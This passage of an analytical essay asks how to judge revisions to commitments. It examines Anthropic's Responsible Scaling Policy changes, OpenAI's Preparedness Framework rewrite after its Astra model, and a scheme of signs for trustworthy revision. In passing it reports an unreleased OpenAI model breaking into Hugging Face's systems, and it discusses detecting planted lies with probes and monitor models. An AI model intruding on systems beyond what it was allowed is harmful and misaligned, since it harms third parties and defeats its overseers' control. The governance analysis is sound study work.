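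A pledge to pause AI development has a similar weakness. A company may hope the pledge will make its staff finish safeguards early, lead rivals to match it, and persuade governments that the danger is real. Few of them will respond if they expect the company to release the model anyway. But if the model is ready before the safeguards are, pausing is expensive, and the company will be tempted to change the pledge. Thomas Hobbes described this difficulty in 1651, when he argued that sovereigns are not bound by their own laws because "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

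### The case for exceptions

A promise without exceptions can also do harm. If the river changed course and threatened the houses on the hill, a government that had sworn never to build a barrier would have to let the houses flood or break its word. It could instead promise never to build one unless the river moves. Families would still have no reason to settle on the flood plain, because they can't move the river. But if the government promised never to build one "unless we think it necessary", they would settle there, knowing that the government would think it necessary once they had.

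The gold standard worked partly because it allowed an exception of the first kind. The Bank of England promised to exchange its notes for gold at a fixed price, stopped in 1797 during the war with France, and resumed at the old price in 1821. Michael Bordo and Kydland later argued that a suspension like this did little harm to a government's credibility, because everyone could see there was a war and people expected the old price to return when it ended.

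A company could write a similar escape clause into a pledge about AI. The obvious condition is that its rivals are being reckless, but that is harder for outsiders to check than whether there is a war.

### Nine versions of one policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

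The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions. The table separates clarifications from substantive changes, though the distinction is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Version | Date | Clarifications | Main changes of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Which attackers the safeguards must stop | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
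| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | | Complete rewrite without the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Some changes to the AI research threshold |
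| 3.2 | April 2026 | | The trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Terminology | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold not met if AI progress overall is steady or slowing | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with normal clearance; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

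Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic's own labels are an unreliable guide to which changes matter. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) described version 2.1 as "minor updates", although that version also dropped the commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time its models reached the current one. It called version 2.2 "a minor revision", but that version narrowed the security standard for models that could help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic put the standard into force for the first time eight days later.

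Anthropic's reason was that it thought this kind of misuse was more likely to come from many people tricking a public model than from an employee stealing one. That is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2024, when it would have looked less like a way to meet a deadline.

Sometimes a change was both convenient and sensible. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

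### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. It also turned some of the stricter safeguards planned for future models, such as protection against theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

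In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, saying whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, its board and the trust must approve the report. It also publishes a list of safety goals, but these are "not hard commitments".

Version 3.4 also contains two conditional promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, and the other applies if all its main competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched. These promises are weaker than the Bank of England's exception for war, because Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold and expects it often won't have enough information to know. The first promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant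 lead.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also reported that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the strictest security it had in mind might be impossible for one company to achieve.

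Williams and Freund also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic learned after 2023 that the tests were ambiguous and governments were slow, and it was right to change its beliefs about both. Competition is a weaker reason to revise the pledge, because it was already well known in 2023. A pledge to pause is also most needed when rivals carry on, because a company would lose much less by pausing if everyone else stopped too.

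Anthropic's best defence is that keeping the pledge might hurt the people it was meant to protect. Someone who breaks a promise for Saturday because a better invitation came along has no such defence. If pausing alone would make a catastrophe more likely, most of the public would presumably want Anthropic to carry on. But that is disputed, and the company that decided the question had a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". An escape clause would have released it from the pledge only if that happened.

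### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The old policy already had an escape clause, which Anthropic had made easier to use. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government. In 2026 it gave up the pledge itself, so it no longer needed the clause.

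Williams and Freund published their assessment with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but speak only for themselves. They disliked the change at first but came to support it. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind if it had to pause, kept the pledge and used the escape clause, or dropped the pledge openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also welcome the risk reports, though they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

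However, they think Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them, and they understand why some people now have less confidence in its new commitments. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own pledges without publishing anything like the new reports. They were less worried than others about the lost pledge because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That is hardly reassuring, because if well-informed observers didn't expect the company to keep its word, the pledge already had little influence on rivals or governments, much like the announcement about the flood barrier.

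Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic has no equivalent of the sailors, since its own chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and its own board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

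Critics who call this a broken promise argue that many people tolerated Anthropic building powerful models on the understanding that it would stop if its safeguards fell short. Some Anthropic employees had spoken of the policy as a strong commitment. Anyone who joined or supported the company for that reason can't get those years back. One critic suggested that Anthropic should now describe itself as "intending" to do things rather than as committed to them.

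These critics argued that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't cancel what is owed to people who relied on it. Few of them wanted Anthropic to carry out a pointless pause just because it had said it would. Their argument seems right. Even if Anthropic had good reason to change the policy, others can reasonably rely less on its next pledge.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI published its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and loosened it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk". Under the new version, it would consider releasing one with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. The change was less drastic than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards.

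*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions OpenAI attached to this escape clause. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The clause's trigger is better than Anthropic's judgement of its own lead, because outsiders can see when a rival releases a model. But OpenAI would still decide whether the rival's model was dangerous and poorly protected.

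On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, and that OpenAI agreed.

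Eleven days later, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to Astra and to another unreleased model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that rewrites its rules so soon after they slow it down deserves suspicion, but most of the changes OpenAI announced made the rules harder to meet.

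OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) introduced a requirement for stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout its training. The company had already paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. By November, OpenAI was letting four outside groups evaluate its models from inside the company, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

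Other parts are less settled. OpenAI did not withdraw the 2025 escape clause in any of its August and September announcements about Astra. It calls full safety cases (rigorous arguments that a system is safe) an "aspirational north star", so this part is closer to a goal than a rule. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and four days later judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The framework allows this, but OpenAI was judging its own work.

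It is also unclear who was applying the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Does the change suit the company?

Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, but that count doesn't show that the February 2026 rewrite mattered more than the other seven revisions combined.

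The direction of the changes is more informative than their frequency. Suppose one kind of company revises its pledges when it learns something, and half of its changes happen to be convenient for it. Another kind revises them when they become inconvenient, and 90% of its changes are convenient. Five convenient changes in a row multiply the odds that a company is the second kind by (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19. If one of the five is inconvenient, the odds are multiplied by only (0.9/0.5)⁴ × (0.1/0.5), or about 2. These figures are invented, but they show why one inconvenient change can offset several convenient ones.

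However, a stricter rule has to place a real burden on the company to make up for a looser one. Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules that could stop it from training or releasing a model and mostly tightened the rules about what it must publish. There are exceptions in both groups, such as the weapons threshold it added in 2025 and the smaller readership for unredacted reports. But publishing a report burdens the company much less than delaying a model, so the tighter reporting rules only partly offset the loss of the pledge.

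OpenAI gave up more with its 2026 changes, since it delayed its own training. But a company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems may tighten its rules because customers and regulators are watching. A company can also benefit from stricter rules if they bind its competitors. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards, which might burden smaller developers more than OpenAI.

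After the release of version 3.0, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had any faith in Anthropic's policy, and he asked other people to "not always be surprised in the same direction". This is the Bayesian rule that you can't expect your credence to move in a known direction. Someone who expects a company to loosen its pledge whenever it is about to become burdensome should discount the pledge today. Readers who looked for a written prediction by Yudkowsky couldn't find any, though one reader recalled him saying it to a room of more than thirty people in 2024. Mikhail Samin has a clearer claim to foresight, because he published an essay calling Anthropic untrustworthy three months before the rewrite.

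### Timing and notice

A convenient change to a pledge is more suspicious if it comes just before the pledge would apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but said this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic's safety policy would have required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so the revision changed its practice less than its written policy.

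Anthropic gave earlier warning for its higher safety levels, which its models had not reached. This is better than keeping quiet until a pause is due. OpenAI's timing was worse, since it announced its rewrite after its framework had begun to constrain it. But this matters less because the rewrite mostly asked more of OpenAI, and late changes are a bad sign mainly when they make a pledge easier to keep.

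A company can warn people before a pledge applies without warning them before a change to it takes effect. Version 3.0 came into force the day Anthropic announced it, and version 3.4 lets the company publish changes as late as the day they take effect. If Anthropic had to announce any loosening a year ahead, it could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't easily rewrite a rule to suit its next model. Staff, customers and governments would also have time to object. However, Anthropic would have to keep a harmful rule for a year, which might be serious if the rule blocked a better safeguard.

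Anthropic has since done more than its policy clearly required. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met one of its non-binding goals, on testing its own safeguards, almost three months early. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In April, one critic of version 3.0 had promised to admit error if Anthropic paused for a long time at real cost to itself.

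The pause is narrower than the one in the old pledge, which covered training as well as release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and describes the company's steps as voluntary. These steps are good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety. But rivals and governments could not have counted on the pause when making plans, because Anthropic had kept the right to decide whether to pause.

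## Which signs distinguish healthy revision from the lack of a stable core?

An outsider seldom has time to study a group's whole history before deciding whether to trust its latest change of plan. The eight signs in the next table draw on the cases from philosophy, economics and AI safety. Each has a scoring rule, so two people who read the same documents should give the same scores.

Both readers should first write down the old version, the new version and the date of the change, because people who disagree about a revision are often comparing different things. A sign gets a yes if a reader can point to a document that meets the rule, a no if the documents show that the revision fails it, and a question mark if they don't settle the matter.

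| Sign | Score yes if |
|---|---|
| Prior trigger | A document dated before the result names that result and the claim or method it would end |
| New exclusion | The reader can name a possible result, still unknown, that the new version rules out and the old one allowed (for a definition, a case; for a pledge, an action) |
| Kept successes | The new version still accounts for every result the group had publicly called a success (for a pledge, it keeps every protection already in force) |
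| Convergence | No version brings back something that an earlier one dropped, and the failure that prompted the change has not recurred |
| Named core | The announcement lists at least one commitment that still holds and that a rival would reject |
| Real cost | The change leaves the group with less money, less freedom to act, or without a claim or tool it was known for |
| Error record | The group has publicly listed, with dates, at least one earlier claim that it now thinks false, and the original is still available |
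| Outside check | People who don't need the group's permission can test the main claim behind the change |

### How each sign can mislead

When researchers publish in advance what would trigger a revision, and then revise after it occurs, this suggests that results changed their minds, as in the three-type model. But they can pick a trigger that is almost certain to occur, or publish a dozen so that one is bound to fit. A reader should ask how likely the trigger seemed when they published it.

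Lakatos's work on the history of mathematics shows why a revision should exclude something new. Mathematicians once conjectured that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for every solid with flat faces, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits the conjecture, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame, with 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, gives 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can save the conjecture by restricting it to solids without tunnels, but if they keep adding restrictions like this, they may end up saying only that the formula holds wherever it holds. A bolder repair is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*t*, where *t* is the number of tunnels and no face has a hole in it. This covers the picture frame, and for a frame with two openings it rules out every answer except −2.

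Readers can quickly spot a revision that excludes nothing by checking whether the old version is a special case of the new one. For example, economists can recover the older New Keynesian equation from the 1999 version by setting the term for past inflation to zero, so the newer equation allows everything the older one did. Even when a revision does exclude a result, the exclusion is worth little if nobody thought that result was likely.

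If the new version of an agenda keeps the old version's successes, the researchers have probably added to what they knew rather than just swapping one guess for another. However, the group itself decides what counts as a success. The test is inconclusive for a group that has never had a success, because it had nothing to keep.

Convergence suggests that repairs are working, but this sign can mislead. Returning to an earlier position is sometimes right, as when Carnap returned to incomplete verification. Several groups may also converge because they are copying one another. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes people who each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn which colour they think is more common in it. If the first three say red, a fourth person who has drawn two blue marbles and one red should still say red. Those after her reason in the same way,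 so a long run of "red" may depend on the first one or two draws. If five alignment groups adopt the same new claim in one year, their agreement could be equally weak evidence for it.

When researchers state which commitments they still hold, readers can notice if they later drop one. This helps only if the commitment is specific, so the rule requires one that a rival would reject. Even a specific commitment may have lasted only because nothing has tested it.

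A change that goes against the researchers' own interests is less likely to be an excuse. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic who thinks financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". But a convenient change can be correct, and researchers can give up a good idea even when doing so hurts them badly.

An error record shows that researchers notice their mistakes, though they may list the small ones and leave out the large ones. Outside checks protect against this, but a checkable result may still not matter much. *Out of Control* (2025) criticises alignment research because it often consists of observations about specific models, which makes results hard to generalise or compare. An outsider could confirm such a result and learn little about other models.

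### The signs applied to twelve revisions

Byrnes isn't in this table because he has kept the same core.

| Revision | Prior trigger | New exclusion | Kept successes | Convergence | Named core | Real cost | Error record | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer's repaired criterion, 1946 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra conditions on knowledge, from 1963 | No | Yes | ? | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
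| Putnam on mind and truth, from 1976 | No | ? | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phelps and Friedman's Phillips curve, 1967–68 | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | ? | Yes |
| Past inflation in the New Keynesian curve, 1999 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Fama and French's five factors, 2015 | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| MIRI's turn to policy, 2023 | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
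| Wentworth's change of target, 2022 | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| Christiano's three problems, 2018–2025 | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind's move away from SAEs, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's new training rules, 2026 | No | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? | No |

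Adding up the yeses would be a mistake. Ayer's repair gets five, but it failed within three years. Phelps and Friedman's revision gets only four, although it was the clearest success in the history of the Phillips curve. Ayer was candid about his errors, but his criterion still didn't work. Phelps and Friedman's revision suited Friedman, who already distrusted government attempts to steer the economy, but it ruled out a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, a claim anyone could check against official statistics.

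The most direct evidence that revised claims are true is that they rule out new outcomes, keep the successes of the old claims and pass outside checks. Stating in advance what would trigger a revision, giving up something real to make it and recording errors are better evidence of the authors' honesty.

The column for prior triggers has no clear yes. Nearly every group lacks a prior trigger, so its absence is weak evidence about any particular group, but a real one would set a group apart. This evidence suggests that the three-type model's estimate that 70% of a responsive agenda's revisions follow a stated test was too high.

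### Scoring Plumbline

Suppose that Plumbline's researchers stop using probes and start using a second AI that reads the model's written reasoning. Their announcement looks impressive.

| Sign | What a reader finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior trigger | A paper from March says they will drop the probes if these miss more than a third of 120 planted lies. In June the probes miss 52. | Yes |
| New exclusion | They predict that the second AI will catch at least 80 of 120 new lies in a model nobody has tested yet. | Yes |
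| Kept successes | The second AI catches all 30 of the rehearsed lies that the probes had caught. | Yes |
| Convergence | This is their first change of method. | ? |
| Named core | They still think the main danger is a single model with a hidden goal. | Yes |
| Real cost | They say they gave up a £2 million contract for probes. The funder's records show that it had cancelled the contract a month earlier. | No (faked) |
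| Error record | They have overwritten the old web page and published no list of failed claims. | No (missing) |
| Outside check | They have released the lies, the models and the code. | Yes |

The faked cost should worry the reader much more than the missing error record. Suppose honest groups accidentally misdescribe a cost like this in one of 50 announcements, while groups that mainly manage their image do it in one of five. The false statement about the contract then makes the odds that Plumbline is mainly managing its image ten times higher. If half of honest groups and 80% of image-managing groups keep no error record, the missing record makes those odds only 1.6 times higher.

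Neither finding changes how many lies the second AI will catch. The reader can trust the new method as far as the tests support it, and check everything the researchers say about themselves.

### Faking and hindsight

If funders reward these signs, groups will learn to display them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) already proposes enforceable norms, including preregistration, which means publishing a study's design before running it. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), critics call it "safetywashing" when developers substitute benchmark scores for meeting ethical standards.

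Simulations suggest that rewarding apparent success can do harm. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated scientists who copied parts of one another's theories, running the model 2,301 times. The scientists always overestimated how good their theories were. When they preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, they explored fewer possibilities and overestimated even more. When they tuned their habits to maximise apparent success, their actual success fell.

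Some of these signs are much harder to fake than others. Anyone can list a few small errors or name a commitment, but it is harder to make a correct prediction about a model that nobody has tested. Even researchers who publish a trigger for revision only to impress a funder will find it awkward to ignore the result when it arrives. Funders should give most weight to signs that depend on events the group doesn't control, and choose which statements to check without telling the group beforehand.

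Hindsight is a more serious problem for the table of twelve revisions. Ayer's repair gets a "no" for new exclusions only because Church refuted it in 1949. A careful reader in 1947 would have given it a "yes" for new exclusions, since it blocked Berlin's argument, and a question mark for convergence. It would then have had six yeses, as many as DeepMind's change has now. Lakatos's standard has the same problem, as the recovery of neural networks showed.

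Readers can still use the signs to make a tentative prediction about an agenda, provided they rely only on documents that existed at the time. Someone could test whether the signs predict anything by scoring twenty alignment agendas now, publishing the scores, and comparing them with what each agenda has achieved five years later. Without such a test, the choice of signs depends on argument and a few memorable cases.

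### Little feedback and no shared framework

Some core claims can't yield novel predictions that researchers can test now, because the systems they concern don't exist yet. No current model can show whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, for example. But most agendas also include claims about present models, or at least about mathematics. ARC's researchers can compare their estimates with what a network does, and DeepMind's could find out whether sparse autoencoders beat a simpler method. To address the complaint in *Out of Control*, researchers can make predictions about several models, including unreleased ones.

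For the rest of the core, the fair score is a question mark, whether the agenda keeps changing or has stayed the same.

Alignment also has no framework that all its researchers share. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that the goal itself is poorly defined, because it presumes that human values are stable and identifiable enough to align anything with. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* finds no agreed meaning for "value alignment", and *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for the field's sub-communities to develop a shared terminology. Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "paradigm" for a shared framework. People should expect the foundations of such a field to change.

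That is a good reason not to count a change of foundations as a fault, but researchers should still say what they dropped and why. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated what a healthy change might look like in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* They gave sixteen artificial chemists two theories of burning: the phlogiston theory, on which a burning substance releases a material and should get lighter, and the oxygen theory, on which it takes in gas and should get heavier. For 80 rounds the substances got lighter, and the chemists came to favour phlogiston. When the substances began to get heavier, the chemists became unsure which theory was right, and then settled on oxygen. Chemists who could hold only one model adjusted their estimates but gave no sign that their explanation had changed.

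A young alignment group could make changes in its views visible by naming the main rival to its own account and regularly publishing its credence in each. The group can't list a rival that nobody has thought of yet, but if it adopts such an idea three times in a row, readers can hardly tell whether evidence played any part.

### Stubbornness can help a field

A group can deserve little trust and still be useful to its field. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked readers to imagine that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had followed the evidence exactly, they would all have abandoned the theory at once, leaving nobody to find out whether it could recover. Kitcher thought chemistry benefited because Joseph Priestley held out longer than was reasonable. Geology similarly benefited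 from Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when it seemed physically impossible.

Kitcher's model has *N* scientists and two methods, at most one of which will work. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is its chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how much each extra person helps. The chance that somebody succeeds is highest when the number using the first method is

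*N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*.

Suppose there are 100 scientists, *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1. The best division puts 53 or 54 of them on the better method and the rest on the worse one. The chance of success is then 0.89, compared with 0.60 if all 100 use the better method.

Scientists who only want a prize can do almost as well. If everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to win, some will leave a crowded method for a less crowded one. In this example, they settle with 68 on one method and 32 on the other, and the chance of success is still about 0.89. Kitcher thought that perseverance and personal loyalty could also help spread scientists across methods.

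Dividing the work isn't always best. For two rival theories with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being true, Kitcher found that scientists should split up if

*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁.

Here *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its present problems, *u*₁ is the value of everyone working on the true theory from the start, and *u*₂ is the smaller value of settling the question after a split. If *u*₂ is half of *u*₁ and the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, scientists should split up whenever *p* is above 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, they should all back the better theory, whatever *p* is.

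These results depend on scientists knowing what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people. Each scientist was rewarded for how much they added to a project's chance of success. When the scientists could see only half the distance needed to see everyone, most of them chose the easy project. When they could see less than a third of that distance, nobody worked on the hard one. Alignment groups that keep their plans private could cause the same problem.

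In 2010 Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between two methods that succeed, say, 50% and 50.1% of the time. Each scientist uses the method she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of her contacts, and updates by Bayes' theorem. If everyone sees every result, an unlucky early run can persuade them all to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, because its author had used a stain that shows them poorly. For decades afterward, most researchers set aside the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, although it was correct.

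In the model, scientists were more likely to settle on the better method if they had fewer contacts or began with stubborn beliefs. When both were true, they often failed to agree before the simulation ended, so stubborn beliefs helped only if the scientists eventually gave them up.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) narrowed this result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by rerunning the model with different parameters. When the better method succeeded 51% of the time, having fewer contacts improved the group's chance of being right by less than two percentage points. At 52.5%, it made no difference. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything were right 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds to agree, while groups in which each scientist had two contacts were always right but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues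 concluded that groups facing hard problems need stricter standards of evidence, or members who keep exploring both options, more than they need less communication.

The benefit of temporary disagreement has held up better. Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, found it in six families of models, though groups took longer to agree. The main exceptions were easy problems and people with conflicting incentives. The models also assume that people can agree on how good a solution is once they see it, and alignment researchers often can't. Stubborn groups may therefore keep alignment researchers divided for longer than is useful.

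One remedy is for groups to publish both their results and how strongly they favour each rival theory. In another of their simulations, Hallgren and colleagues had eight chemists measure how much gas substances absorbed when burned, and another eight measure how the substances' mass changed. When the two groups exchanged only their estimates under each theory, those who measured gas continued to favour phlogiston. When they also exchanged their credences in the theories, both groups came to favour oxygen.

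### What to ask

A funder should ask how many other people already work on the approach, since Kitcher's model can justify funding the second-best idea when many people are working on the best one. She should then ask the researchers which result would make them stop and when they expect to have it. If they can't answer, she can still make a small grant for a first test, but she shouldn't treat their confidence as a reason to make a large one.

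A new researcher has more to lose from a change of core, because she may spend years learning a method that the group then drops. She should compare the group's oldest public statement with its newest and ask former members why they differ. She should also ask which of her skills would still be useful if the core changed again in three years, and whether junior staff may publish results that embarrass the group.

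A policymaker should ask which of an agenda's claims a proposed rule depends on, and whether the rule would still make sense if the researchers gave up those claims. A requirement to report dangerous incidents would survive most changes in alignment theory, but a requirement to use one group's probes might not. She also doesn't have to believe the best available agenda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that even Lakatos thought people must accept a failing programme just because it has no better rival. If the rule relies on a company's pledge, she should also ask who outside the company can check that the pledge is being kept, and how much notice the company must give before changing it.
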